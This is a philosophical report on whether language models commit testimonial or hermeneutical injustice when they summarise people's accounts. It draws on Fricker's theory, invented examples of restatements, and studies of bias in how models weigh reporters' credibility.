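# Can language models commit testimonial or hermeneutical injustice when they restate people's accounts?

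## The two injustices, and what a model does when it restates an account

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone as a knower, meaning a person who knows things, can tell others about them and can make sense of their own life. The term, from moral philosophy and the theory of knowledge, came into wide use with a 2007 book by the British philosopher Miranda Fricker, who identified two forms. In testimonial injustice, a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than they are due because of prejudice about their social identity. In hermeneutical injustice (from the Greek for interpretation), a person struggles to make an experience understood because society lacks shared concepts for it, and it lacks them because people like that person had little part in forming its shared concepts.

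Fricker's cases are mostly encounters between people, such as a witness facing a jury. But much of what people say about themselves now reaches others through a language model. For example, a model may draft a clinical note from what a patient says, or summarize residents' comments on a housing plan for officials. In this report, an account is what a person says or writes about their own experience or knowledge, and a restatement is a summary or paraphrase of an account, made by a person or a model for someone else to read. Whether a speaker can suffer either of Fricker's two injustices through a model's restatement depends a good deal on how she defines them.

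### Testimonial injustice

Anyone who listens to a speaker has to decide, usually without noticing, how far to believe them. In *Testimonial Injustice*, the opening chapter of *Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker (2007) says the hearer's duty is to match the credibility they give to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth. A credibility deficit is the shortfall when they give less. Even a small deficit can matter, as in Fricker's example of accent. Hardly anyone rejects an obviously believable statement because of the speaker's accent, but prejudice can slightly lower the speaker's credibility, and sometimes that is enough to stop the hearer from believing a statement they would otherwise have believed.

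Fricker (2008), summarising her book in *Forum on Miranda Fricker's Epistemic Injustice*, treats testimony as a broad category. It includes speech, writing, signing and even song, as well as indirect testimony such as what we learn from newspapers, so the speaker and hearer need not be in the same place.

Fricker counts a credibility deficit as a testimonial injustice only when prejudice causes it, so many deficits are not injustices. She imagines an ethicist who looks a man up online and takes him for a medic because his university lists him under medical sciences. When he criticises a position in her specialism, the ethicist discounts what he says. He is in fact a medical ethicist and gets less credibility than he deserves, but Fricker sees no testimonial injustice because the mistake was honest. She says the same even if the search was hopelessly careless, which would make the ethicist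 a poor researcher but not an unjust one. Fricker admits that this is largely a point about terminology, and that others may prefer to call innocent errors a weak form of testimonial injustice.

Fricker is most concerned with identity prejudice, a judgement about a social group that resists counter-evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* shows why the resistance is essential, using a case Fricker borrows from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Solomon, a boy in a small rural community, grows up believing that women are worse than men at abstract thinking, and nothing around him counts against the belief. He is wrong but not irrational. If he keeps the belief after studying beside very capable women at university, he is prejudiced. Prejudice can also affect people who don't hold a prejudiced belief. Fricker describes a feminist who sincerely believes the sexes are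 equal but still reacts badly to female political candidates.

Fricker's theory centres on the testimonial injustices she calls systematic, which come from prejudices that affect a person in many parts of life. Racial prejudice, for example, affects people at work, at school and in court. Fricker is also willing to call it a testimonial injustice when referees at a science journal treat a paper unfairly because they dislike its research method, though that prejudice may never affect the author outside academic work.

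Fricker's main illustration is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, a young Black man, Tom Robinson, is accused of raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. The defence shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and that a machinery accident in boyhood disabled Robinson's left arm. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. The worst moment of his testimony comes when the prosecutor asks why he did so many chores for Ewell without pay. Robinson answers honestly that he felt sorry for her, and he loses whatever trust the jurors had in him, because a Black man's pity for a white girl implies that he is in some way better off than she is. Fricker insists that the jurors convict Robinson because they do not believe him, rather than out of spite towards a man they secretly think innocent. This is why his lawyer ends by pleading with them, half under his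 breath, to believe him.

In *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker (2017) later made sincere misjudgement a condition of testimonial injustice, which excludes deliberate manipulation. Her example is the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*, in which Ripley, a murderer, exploits the sexism of the 1950s so that his victim's father, Greenleaf, dismisses the correct suspicions of the victim's fiancée, Marge, as female intuition. Greenleaf commits the testimonial injustice because he misjudges Marge. Ripley knows she is right, so what he does is wicked but is not testimonial injustice. The distinction matters whenever a go-between relays someone's account, since the party who shapes what the audience hears may not be the party who misjudges the speaker. Fricker adds that sincerity is no excuse, because she takes prejudiced thinking to be almost always culpable to some degree.

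### Hermeneutical injustice

*Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023), a doctoral thesis on hermeneutical injustice, describes the case of Carmita Wood, whose trouble began before anyone could believe or disbelieve her. Wood, a Black single mother of two, took a job in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. Five years later she became an administrative assistant, the first woman in the post, and the promotion brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor. He would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers, or stand in her line of sight and jiggle his hand in his pocket. By 1974 the stress had given her chronic arm pain that several doctors failed to relieve. She applied for a transfer, did not get one, and quit.

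She then applied for unemployment benefit, and an official asked why she had left. Wood didn't know how to describe it, so she said her reasons were personal. The New York Department of Labor rejected her claim, then rejected it again on appeal. In 1975 she went for help to a former colleague, Lin Farley, and Farley's feminist discussion group. The members discovered that they had all been through something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting. To advertise it, they needed a name for what had happened to them, and somebody suggested "sexual harassment".

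The professor wronged Wood by harassing her, but Fricker focuses on what happened at the benefits office. Wood's answer, "personal", was true but useless to her. She could have said that the professor made her uncomfortable, but that would not have distinguished harassment from minor discomforts. Fricker calls such inadequate descriptions ill-fitting meanings. A group's hermeneutical resources are the words and concepts available to it for making sense of experience, and Wood's society had none that fitted hers. Fricker argues that this gap resulted from hermeneutical marginalisation, because women had a subordinate place, or no place, in the practices that produce and spread such concepts. The core of her definition is that someone suffers hermeneutical injustice when such marginalisation keeps a significant part of their social experience out of collective understanding. The marginalisation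 makes the harm unfair rather than merely unlucky.

The official at the benefits office may have listened with perfect goodwill. Fricker stresses that a hearer can try in earnest to understand and still fail, because the difficulty is objective. She therefore describes hermeneutical injustice as purely structural, with no perpetrator. The harm still falls on one side. In an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from her book, doctor and patient both lacked the concept of post-partum depression before medicine recognised it, but only the patient suffered for it. If the doctor also took her less seriously because she was a woman, she suffered testimonial injustice as well.

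Fricker thought that Wood herself did not understand what had happened to her. Clanchy and several earlier critics find this hard to reconcile with Wood's decision to seek out a feminist discussion group in particular. Wood certainly lacked a way to make the official understand. Later philosophers, including Elizabeth Anderson and Trystan Goetze, have extended the account to groups that have adequate concepts of their own which outsiders do not share. This is important for restatements because a speaker may have exactly the right word and the restatement may drop it.

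Black feminists had worked on these problems long before 2007. Clanchy notes that in 1892 Anna Julia Cooper blamed white men's dominance of the "world of thought" for inaccurate and unfair descriptions of Black women's condition. Patricia Hill Collins, who later analysed the images that make racism and poverty look natural, has warned against crediting Fricker with the first theory, and *Resisting Epistemic Oppression* repeats the warning. Berenstain adds in *White Feminist Gaslighting* that Fricker's telling of the sexual harassment story leaves out the women of colour who had theorised such harassment for as long as they had experienced it.

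Berenstain also disputes where Fricker draws the line between injustice and bad luck. If a poorly understood medical condition affects someone's social behaviour, Fricker considers that person merely unlucky. Berenstain, following the philosopher Shelley Tremain, replies that failures to understand disabled people predictably result from how society and medicine treat disability. If Berenstain is right, hermeneutical injustice is much more common than Fricker's book suggests.

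### How a language model restates an account

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it gives high probability to whatever comes next in a passage. The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a piece of one. Further training, on examples and ratings of good answers, makes the program respond to a request for a summary with a summary. To produce one, it takes in the request and the account together, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The probability of a whole restatement with tokens w₁ to wₙ, given an account A, is therefore a product:

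P(w₁ | A) × P(w₂ | A, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | A, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each token in the restatement depends on the account, the tokens already written, and the patterns the model learned in training. If the model writes "claims" early on, that word affects the probability of every later token.

This loop has no separate stage for deciding what matters, but the differences between an account and its restatement look like the results of four operations: selecting, compressing, rewording and attributing. Human note-takers perform the same four. Hypothetical summaries of Robinson's testimony and Wood's story show what each operation can change.

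Selecting means choosing which parts of the account to keep. A summary of Robinson's testimony that included his running away from the Ewell house but left out Mayella Ewell's attempt to kiss him could make him look guilty even if every sentence in it were true.

Compressing puts what is left into fewer words, usually losing how often something happened, how long it lasted and what caused it. A model could reduce three years of the professor's behaviour, the pain in Wood's arm and the failed transfer to "left owing to workplace stress", and a reader could not recover those details from the phrase.

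Rewording an account risks misclassifying the experience, because a new word puts it in a new category. If the reader's vocabulary has no category that fits, the experience tends to end up in the nearest familiar one. A clerk who tried to help Wood by expanding her answer to "felt uncomfortable at work" would have misclassified her experience in this way.

An attribution shows whose statement it is and how much the writer trusts it. A writer can report that Robinson "explained" that he ran because he was scared, that he "claimed" that he ran because he was scared, or that he "admitted" running. These verbs give him different standing as a witness, even though the event is the same.

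Because language models predict likely words, their summaries tend to use the words that summaries usually contain. Dialect grammar is presumably rare in personnel files, and so is a Shona word for distress in English-language clinical notes, so a model will probably favour more common phrases somewhat. The strength of this tendency has to be measured, and a request to keep the speaker's own words will weaken it.

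A person who takes a statement face to face can ask what the speaker means. Fricker's remedy for hermeneutical injustice, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, relies on this. The good hearer treats a halting story as a possible sign that the language is inadequate, keeps the conversation going, and reserves judgement if there is no time. A model that summarises a finished transcript cannot ask the speaker what they mean, and the reader, who might have asked, often sees only the summary.

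### Two invented accounts

The following accounts are invented, and so are the restatements.

| | Account | Model's restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | "My supervisor be messing with my hours." | "She claims her supervisor is changing her hours." |
| Kufungisisa | A Shona speaker says she has had kufungisisa ("thinking too much") since burial rites were left undone. | "Reports depression after a bereavement." |

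The woman with the supervisor speaks African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans use. It has its own grammatical rules, though outsiders often hear it as standard English with mistakes in it. For example, AAE speakers use an uninflected "be" before a verb ending in "-ing" to mark a habit, which linguists call habitual "be". "My supervisor be messing with my hours" means that this happens regularly, and it can be true on a day when the supervisor has left the hours alone, whereas "is messing" would describe something going on now. In standard English, "keeps messing" means much the same as "be messing".

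"Is changing her hours" no longer conveys a pattern. Someone in HR who reads it will probably picture a single change to the rota, and perhaps a routine one, because "changing" doesn't hint at mischief as "messing with" does.

The verb "claims" also matters. In ordinary reporting, "says" is neutral about whether a statement is true, while "claims" suggests that the writer doubts it, and nothing in this account gives any reason for doubt. The verb doesn't always suggest doubt. Insurers use it routinely, and a model that wrote "claims" for every employee would not be treating this one as less credible than the others. The word alone therefore can't prove prejudice, but it can pass a credibility deficit on to someone who has never met the speaker. Writing "She says her supervisor keeps messing with her hours" would have avoided all of these losses by adding one word.

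In Shona, which is spoken mainly in Zimbabwe, kufungisisa is both a name for distress and an explanation of it. People say that thinking too much has made them anxious, low or physically ill. DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's 2013 diagnostic manual, lists the term among its cultural concepts of distress and relates it to anxiety and post-traumatic stress as well as to depression. The speaker named a condition that overlaps with depression, so "depression" is a reasonable guess and may be correct, but the restatement credits her with a diagnosis she did not state.

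The other half of the sentence, "after a bereavement", leaves out more. In Shona tradition the living owe the dead certain rites, and neglecting these rites can bring trouble on the family. The speaker traces her distress to that neglect, but in the summary it begins with the death. A clinician with only the summary would think of grief, while one who had read the account might also ask whether the family could still hold the ceremony.

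Nobody has doubted this woman's word, since "reports" is a neutral verb. She also had a concept that suited her experience before the model replaced it. The replacement could help her, because a doctor who doesn't know the term kufungisisa learns nothing from it untranslated, and "depression" might get her treated sooner. But the model could have kept the rites and her term, with a translation, by adding about half a dozen words.

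### The question and four answers

Fricker's definitions do not settle whether a language model can commit a testimonial or hermeneutical injustice by producing restatements like these. Testimonial injustice requires a hearer with a prejudice, and it is unclear whether a model is a hearer, or whether a statistical tendency to write "claims" when an account is in certain kinds of English amounts to a prejudice. Hermeneutical injustice requires a gap in shared concepts, but a model's training text may well include the concept that its summary leaves out.

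On one view, the model itself commits the injustice because it treats a speaker's credibility or meaning as a prejudiced hearer would. Others hold that only people can commit it, and that a model is a tool through which developers and users wrong the speaker. On a structural view, the injustice needs no perpetrator and lies in the social arrangements that determine whose words and concepts models reproduce. A fourth view holds that the wrong is misreading the speaker, not disbelieving them. The philosopher Andrew Peet calls this interpretative injustice when prejudicial stereotypes lead a hearer to attribute to someone a message they did not intend.

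## The view that models themselves commit these injustices

Some recent papers state outright that models commit these injustices. In *Equity Bias*, Lockwood (2026) writes that "AI systems commit testimonial and hermeneutical injustice". The examples are recruitment algorithms that ranked minority candidates below equally qualified rivals, and diagnostic tools that misdiagnosed liver disease in women at twice the rate for men. Both are serious failures, but neither involves disbelieving what anyone said, and Lockwood doesn't argue for the word "commit". Lockwood does call AI an "interpretive agent", following the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who used "prejudice" to mean the prior assumptions anyone needs to understand anything. Such prejudice is unavoidable and often harmless, so it can't by itself make a model unjust in Fricker's sense.

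Other papers infer the injustice from poor performance. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, argue that a system that processes Swahili worse than English "effectively treats" the Swahili speaker's testimony as less reliable. But a clerk with weak Swahili would also serve the speaker badly, and Fricker would call that an innocent error unless prejudice caused it. A study of Bengali, *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025), sees "the models' testimonial injustice" in the lower scores models give to sentences that mention a particular gender, religion or nationality. But these scores measure sentiment, or how positive or negative a sentence sounds. A negative sentence can still be believable, and a sentence that mentions a religion need not come from a follower of it.

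*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audits four filters that remove text before training and three guardrails that block a finished model's output. The systems wrongly flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans more often than others. The researchers call this epistemic erasure, which seems right because a filter deletes text before it can be disbelieved.

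Many writers use weaker wording than "commit". Ramsoomair (2025), in *Pressing Matters*, argues that biased training data "perpetuate" both injustices. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) says that algorithms "induce or amplify" them. Mollema (2025), in a taxonomy of AI's epistemic injustices, lists the "discriminatory automation of testimonial prejudice", which leaves open whose prejudice it is. The wording matters because a system can perpetuate an injustice without committing it, as a photocopier does when it copies a libel.

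### Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed's four forms

Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) give a much fuller account in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*. They distinguish four forms of epistemic injustice, only two of which have much to do with restating what somebody said.

In amplified testimonial injustice, a model picks up socially biased views from its training data and spreads them. The main example is misinformation. In January 2023 the company NewsGuard asked ChatGPT to write up 100 false narratives, and it produced 80 of them, including the lie that bereaved parents from the Parkland school shooting were paid actors. ChatGPT wasn't restating anyone's account in this example, but the same mechanism could affect restatements. A model trained on text that doubts members of some group could reproduce that doubt when it summarises a member's complaint.

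Manipulative testimonial injustice is deliberate. For example, 4chan users circulated a guide to making racist propaganda with Microsoft's image generator, and a candidate for the US Congress dismissed the video of George Floyd's murder as a deepfake. Fricker's sincerity condition would exclude anyone who does this knowingly, as it excludes Ripley, but Kay and colleagues argue for including them. For restatements, this form matters only when someone asks for a slanted summary.

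Generative hermeneutical ignorance, in which a model lacks the cultural understanding to represent an experience properly, bears directly on restating. Kay and colleagues illustrate it with images from the generator Midjourney, in which Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors smile at the camera like modern Americans taking a selfie. The model gave them an expression from another culture, much as "depression" gave the Shona speaker a diagnosis from another culture. The comparison is imperfect because a model that can explain kufungisisa when asked, but writes "depression" anyway, has the concept and failed to use it. Fricker also thinks hermeneutical injustice has no perpetrator, so anyone who says that a model commits it departs from her theory.

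The remaining form, hermeneutical access injustice, concerns the information people can get from a model. GPT-3.5 gave higher death tolls for Israeli airstrikes when asked in Arabic than when asked in Hebrew, so what users learned depended on their language. This problem would exist even if models were never used to summarise interviews.

Kay and colleagues add a condition that Fricker's account of jurors and witnesses does not have. In the algorithmic case, the injustice "requires a credibility excess assigned to the algorithm", meaning that people must believe the machine's output over the person it discredits. This is plausible for restatements. A sceptical HR officer who always checks the transcript will not be misled by the word "claims" in a restatement. But the condition also means that the model can't complete the injustice alone, because a person has to trust it too much. Perhaps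 that is why Kay and colleagues call generative AI an "unwitting perpetrator" in one passage and merely "complicit" in another.

### The functional argument

A better case for "commit" comes from functionalism, the view that what makes something a belief or a desire is the job it does and not the material it consists of. Applied to restatements, the argument has four steps:

1. A model that restates an account takes the place of a hearer. It takes in the speaker's words, and the reader gets only what it passes on.
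2. The model treats accounts differently according to markers of the speaker's group, such as dialect grammar or a stated race, so that some speakers come out less credible than others who say the same thing.
3. The difference persists in the face of good evidence that this particular speaker is reliable.
4. Prejudice, in Fricker's definition, lowers a speaker's credibility because of their group and resists evidence to the contrary. The model's tendency does the same job, so the model commits testimonial injustice.

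One objection is that giving someone credibility means believing them to some degree, and models don't believe anything. Ma and Valton (2023) offer a reply in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*. They take a belief to be an attitude in which an agent takes a proposition to be true. Just as spinning metal platters and silicon chips can both make a hard drive because both can store a computer's data, they hold that any state counts as a belief if it disposes its owner to reason and act as though the proposition were true. For readers who can't accept that a program believes things, Ma and Valton are willing to say "belief-like states" instead, and they think this changes little.

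Ma and Valton's main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending. It gave Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, a risk score of 8. It gave Vernon Prater, a white man who had committed two armed robberies and attempted another, a 3. One of them thinks the score in itself wronged Borden, while the other doesn't share that intuition if nobody ever learns of the score or acts on it. This disagreement matters less for restatements, because they are written to be read.

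This view is harder to apply to summaries than to risk scores, though. A risk score is an estimate of how likely something is, but the word "claims" in a summary gives no such estimate and may only be a habit of style. A pattern across tasks would be evidence of a belief-like state. If a model wrote "claims", rated the complaint as improbable when asked, and then recommended that HR take no action, it would be fair to say that the model treats the complaint as doubtful.

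Fricker's theory makes the argument easier because it does not require a prejudiced belief, as her example of the feminist shows. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, extends this idea to software with the story of Mary, who applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics. Mr T rejects her because he believes that women are bad at abstract thought. Ms O does not believe this, but Mary somehow doesn't seem suitable to her. MatGPT, a program trained on the records of past students who went on to successful careers, most of them men, also rejects her. On Johnson's view, all three have the same bias because each moves from the fact that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable. A program can do this without any data on gender if it relies on features that correlate with gender, which Johnson calls the proxy problem. Habitual "be" could be a proxy for race in the same way.

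Johnson's account can't establish that a model shares a prejudiced juror's fault, however, even if the two share a function. The account is deliberately neutral about whether a bias is bad. The human visual system, for example, has a bias toward assuming that light comes from above, and people would see worse without it.

A further difficulty is that Fricker's full definition of a prejudicial stereotype, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires the stereotype to resist counter-evidence "owing to an ethically bad affective investment". Roughly, the prejudiced person has feelings about the group that make them want to keep thinking ill of it. It is hard to see what this could mean for a summariser. A defender of the functional argument could drop the clause, but would then be using a broader concept than Fricker's. Or they could attribute the bad feelings to the people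 whose writing trained the model, but then the prejudice would be those people's rather than the model's. The separate objection that a machine can't be responsible for anything is weaker than it sounds, since *Testimonial Injustice and the Puzzle of Hearer Culpability* (2025) argues that a speaker can suffer testimonial injustice even when the hearer is not to blame.

### The supervisor's hours

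In one example, an employee says "My supervisor be messing with my hours", and a model summarizes her complaint for HR as "She claims her supervisor is changing her hours." Nobody at HR reads her own words, so in that sense the model takes the place of a hearer. But a single summary can't show that her dialect had anything to do with the word "claims".

Showing it would take a comparison. Someone would have to give the model her sentence many times, then the same complaint with "keeps messing", and count the verbs. Suppose, to invent some figures, that "claims" appeared in 30 of 100 summaries of the AAE version and 10 of 100 summaries of the standard English one. The difference in probability is

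P("claims" | "be messing") − P("claims" | "keeps messing") = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20

and since the two sentences mean much the same, the dialect is what costs her.

Next, the tester would add a line to both versions saying that payroll records show nine changes to her shifts in two months. If the word "claims" then nearly disappeared from both sets of summaries, the model would resemble a hearer who relies on a crude cue only until better evidence is available. If the 20-point difference remained, the model would be discounting her account despite the evidence, and the comparison with prejudice would be apt.

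Even then, the argument would cover only part of what went wrong, because dropping the habitual "be" is a mistake about what she meant, not about whether to believe her.

### Evidence that the difference resists evidence

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, ran an experiment close to the one needed for the argument. They tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in ten configurations, mostly the same models at low and high reasoning effort. In their game, one urn holds mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model sees one chip and has to work out which urn it came from. Another participant draws a second chip from the same urn and reports its colour, which the model can't check. The model states how reliable it thinks the reporter is, then uses the report. The researchers varied only the description of the reporter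 between sessions, for example from "a white male professor" to "a Black male professor".

The game has an exact right answer. If a share p of the chips in the red urn are red, and the reporter tells the truth with probability q, a report of "red" should multiply the odds of the red urn by

((1 − p) + q(2p − 1)) / (p − q(2p − 1))

With p at 0.7 and q at 0.8, this is 0.62/0.38, or about 1.6. With q at 0.5 it is exactly 1, so a model that puts the reporter's reliability at 0.5 ignores the report.

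OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at high reasoning effort, ignored 46% of the reporters described as Black and 9% of those described as white. When it did assess a reporter, it assigned slightly more trust to the Black-described ones, at 0.85 against 0.81. Over all sessions, the averages were 0.69 for Black-described reporters and 0.78 for white-described ones, and the true figure was 0.8. This is a credibility deficit caused by the description, since everything else was identical. The pattern does not hold for all models. Claude Opus 5 never ignored a report and assigned Black-described reporters a little extra trust, while the larger OpenAI model, Terra, ignored white-described reporters more often.

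Arnold and colleagues cite Fricker but attribute the deficit to the correction for prejudice, not to prejudice itself. In their view, developers train models not to use race in judging people, and some models comply by not judging them at all. Luna often justified ignoring a report by saying that it doesn't take race into account. In English its justifications named "Black" in 65% of such cases, while in Spanish they named "afrodescendiente" in 70% and "negro" in none, so Luna seems to react to particular words rather than to the group. A functionalist can say that the origin of a tendency doesn't matter, but Fricker's stereotypes are disparaging, and a model that trusts Black reporters more whenever it assesses them doesn't seem to have such a stereotype of them.

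The experiment also tested whether the tendency resisted evidence. In one version, the game lasted twelve rounds, and after each round the model received a score for its estimate and feedback on whether the report had been true. In four of five configurations, the gap in trust between reporters described as Black and those described as white, with identical records, fell below 0.02 by the last rounds. Because Fricker treats resistance to evidence as a criterion of prejudice, this result counts heavily against calling the tendency prejudice.

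Instructions worked much less well than evidence. When the researchers warned Luna, running at low effort, that reports are not always accurate, the racial gap in ignored reports grew from 21 to 35 points. When they told it to treat the description as irrelevant, it ignored 63% to 93% of each group's reports.

A model that summarises a complaint gets one transcript and no feedback, much like Solomon before he went to university, when he was mistaken but not yet prejudiced. The likeness is imperfect because a model's training text presumably contains a great deal about honest and capable people of every group. It is unclear whether a model "has" that evidence while it summarises a different person's complaint, and the functional argument needs an answer to that question.

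### Whether a summariser judges credibility at all

Arnold and colleagues' models judged the reporter because the prompt required a number, whereas a request for a summary doesn't ask how far the model believes the speaker. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) denies that language models judge at all, because the process that generates their output isn't judgement, even when the output looks just like a human's. If so, a model that restates an account is not a hearer in the relevant sense, and the argument fails at its first step.

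This reply does not fully answer a functionalist, who cares about what the process does. Nobody asks human hearers for a credibility rating either. Fricker treats the judgement of credibility as a kind of perception that happens as people listen.

Some evidence suggests that models weigh sources without being told to. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), models estimated a probability and then received new information, either as a plain statement or after the words "Someone said that". With the added words, their estimates moved 2.0, 4.8 and 5.4 points less in the expected direction in the three configurations tested, and more of them moved the wrong way. However, the models had to give probabilities, which an ordinary summary doesn't require, and the experiment didn't vary who the "someone" was.

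Summaries and rewrites can also change how credible a speaker sounds, even when the model doesn't judge the speaker's credibility. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summarising Japanese YouTube videos removed conversational hedges, such as "I guess" and "sort of", and added a smaller number of formal ones. The speakers presumably sound surer than they were as a result. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), models that rewrote personal narratives used fewer phrases like "I saw", by about 0.3 of a standard deviation, and more like "looking back", by about 0.5. This could matter for a witness, because "I saw" indicates that the speaker was there.

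Neither effect requires the model to have an opinion about the speaker, and neither study compares social groups. Losing hedges might even help some people. But the studies do show that "claims" could appear in the employee's summary just because the model prefers the phrasing of formal reports.

The functional argument is therefore more convincing when the model's job includes judging how credible people are, as when it sorts complaints by how well founded they seem. When a model only restates the complaint, the HR officer, not the model, has to decide whether the supervisor did it. If the word "claims" makes the officer doubt the employee, the credibility deficit that Fricker describes is the officer's.

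## The view that only people can commit them, using models as tools

If the doubt raised by the word "claims" is the HR officer's, then perhaps only people commit these injustices, using models as tools. Most people would probably say so without much thought, but writers on AI and epistemic injustice seldom state it outright. Sardelli does in *Epistemic Injustice in the Age of AI*. She considers the objection that AI has no moral accountability and so can't be a cause of epistemic injustice. She answers that AI does not carry out the injustice directly, but helps bring it about by strengthening a mindset in which people treat women as unreliable knowers.

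The more detailed arguments for this view come from philosophers working on other questions. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, ask when a machine's output can be a reason to believe something. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, asks what kind of exchange people have with a language model, and Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, asks who is answerable when a chatbot says something false. Their work supplies premises for denying that models can commit epistemic injustice, but a critic has to add the step from those premises to that conclusion.

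### Prejudice as an attitude

Fricker defines testimonial injustice by the hearer's prejudice, and a prejudice is ordinarily an attitude. A prejudiced person thinks badly of some group, or at least reacts badly to it. Dogkas, in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, argues that language models hold no moral beliefs and only express a compressed statistical average of human norms. On this view, a model that uses the word "claims" more often when restating what AAE speakers say is passing on a habit of the people whose writing trained it, and has no prejudice of its own.

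But a library treats all its readers alike, while the model in this example gives one employee a worse summary than another who said the same thing. Functionalists such as Ma and Valton would say that a state that functions like a prejudice is close enough to being one. Critics can answer that functioning like a prejudice is not enough. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos light will keep doing so whatever the evidence against its reading, but it isn't stubborn, because it never considered that evidence.

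Language models differ somewhat from the scale because they can respond to evidence. In most configurations of Arnold and colleagues' urn game, feedback nearly closed the racial gap in trust. This responsiveness makes it more plausible that a model has attitudes than that a scale does, but it also makes those attitudes look less like prejudice.

Philosophers usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate something, and Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, presumes that current AI systems have no intentions. To avoid the dispute, he proposes treating a system as if it were a human testifier to answer a particular question, without asserting that it is one or stretching the definition. The same approach could be applied to hearers. Someone could imagine the summariser as a clerk who slightly distrusts AAE speakers, predict that it will also rate their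 complaints as less urgent, and then check. The prediction might hold even though there is no clerk. It would not so easily justify blaming the system, because it requires only that the system behave like the clerk.

The argument from attitudes applies only to testimonial injustice. Hermeneutical injustice, as Fricker describes it, does not require a prejudiced hearer. Dogkas, who denies that models have moral beliefs, still warns that they create a systemic risk of hermeneutical injustice.

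### Wronging someone and merely harming them

A critic who concedes the point about attitudes can still appeal to responsibility. To wrong someone is to fail to give them something you owe them, and it seems that only a being that can answer for its conduct owes anybody anything. According to Sparrow and Flenady, holding someone responsible makes sense only if we can conceive of them feeling remorse and deserving punishment. They say we tell remorse from irritation by a person's face and tone of voice, and they ask what it would mean for something that looked like a filing cabinet to feel remorse, and how anyone would find out. They admit that this explanation is controversial because it ties moral agency to having a certain kind of body. But the rest of their case requires only that machines are not moral agents, which they describe as close to a consensus.

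The philosopher Carissa Véliz, who is quoted as calling algorithms "nothing but tools", reaches the same view for a different reason. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, she argues that algorithms are not moral agents because they cannot feel pleasure or pain. When Google's VisionAI gave racist results, people directed their outrage at those who had designed and implemented it.

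Something that can't wrong anyone can still do harm. Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, distinguish harms from wrongs using an example from the sitcom *Everybody Hates Chris*. Chris, a Black teenager at a mostly white school, gets extra help from a teacher who wrongly assumes that he has no father at home and is less able than his classmates. She wrongs him even though the help makes him better off. Harm without a wrong is more familiar. If a flood destroys a patient's medical records and her new doctor doubts her history as a result, she is worse off, but the flood has not treated her unjustly. On the people-only view, a model is like the flood. The employee whose complaint reaches HR as something she "claims" has been harmed, but whether anyone has wronged her depends on what people did.

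Fricker's treatment of Herbert Greenleaf, the father in *The Talented Mr Ripley*, is a problem for this argument. She largely excuses him for the testimonial injustice he does to Marge, because a man of his time and place had little access to the ideas that would have shown him his mistake. McWilliams's *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice* reads Fricker as holding that every testimonial injustice is culpable, both as thinking and as conduct, which is hard to square with her excusing Greenleaf. Her later remark that prejudiced thinking is almost always culpable to some degree may leave just enough room for his case. If Greenleaf can commit an injustice with little or no blame, then the fact that a model can't be blamed doesn't show that it can't commit one.

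Critics have a good answer: Greenleaf has an excuse, whereas a model is exempt. People have an excuse when a demand applied to them and they failed to meet it for reasons they couldn't help. Greenleaf ought to have taken Marge seriously, and if he had learned the truth, he could have seen what he had done to her and apologised. No such demand applies to a baby or a flood or, on this view, to a model. A chatbot will readily produce the words of an apology, but most people would not feel that this settled anything, and the employee would presumably want to hear from her employer.

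So committing these injustices doesn't require being blameworthy, but it may require being the kind of thing that owes people fair treatment. Someone who thinks the model itself commits them could object that the employee loses the same credibility either way. That is true, but the same harm can occur without the same wrong, as when a falling branch leaves the same bruise as a punch.

### What a hearer owes a speaker

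Sparrow and Flenady make the most ambitious argument, which is about listening. They build on the American philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an action with consequences. Someone who says that an object is made wholly of copper is committed to its conducting electricity and not being aluminium, and has to give reasons if challenged. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but shows no sign of leaving, hasn't grasped what her words commit her to. Even if a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things never makes a mistake, it works like a measuring instrument. We can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, but the parrot hasn't asserted it.

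Sparrow and Flenady argue that a machine cannot assert anything, because nobody can hold it responsible for its output. In their view, that output gives nobody a reason for belief until a person vouches for it. They call this the testimony gap.

They discuss machines that give testimony, but a summariser also receives it, so their argument needs extending to hearers. Brandom's theory makes this fairly easy because speakers and hearers take part in the same practice. A hearer keeps track of what the speaker has committed herself to and is entitled to say, and others can challenge the hearer's verdict. The practice rests on mutual recognition. In Brandom's example, whether I count as a good chess player depends on people whose judgement of chess I respect, and nobody else's opinion can change it.

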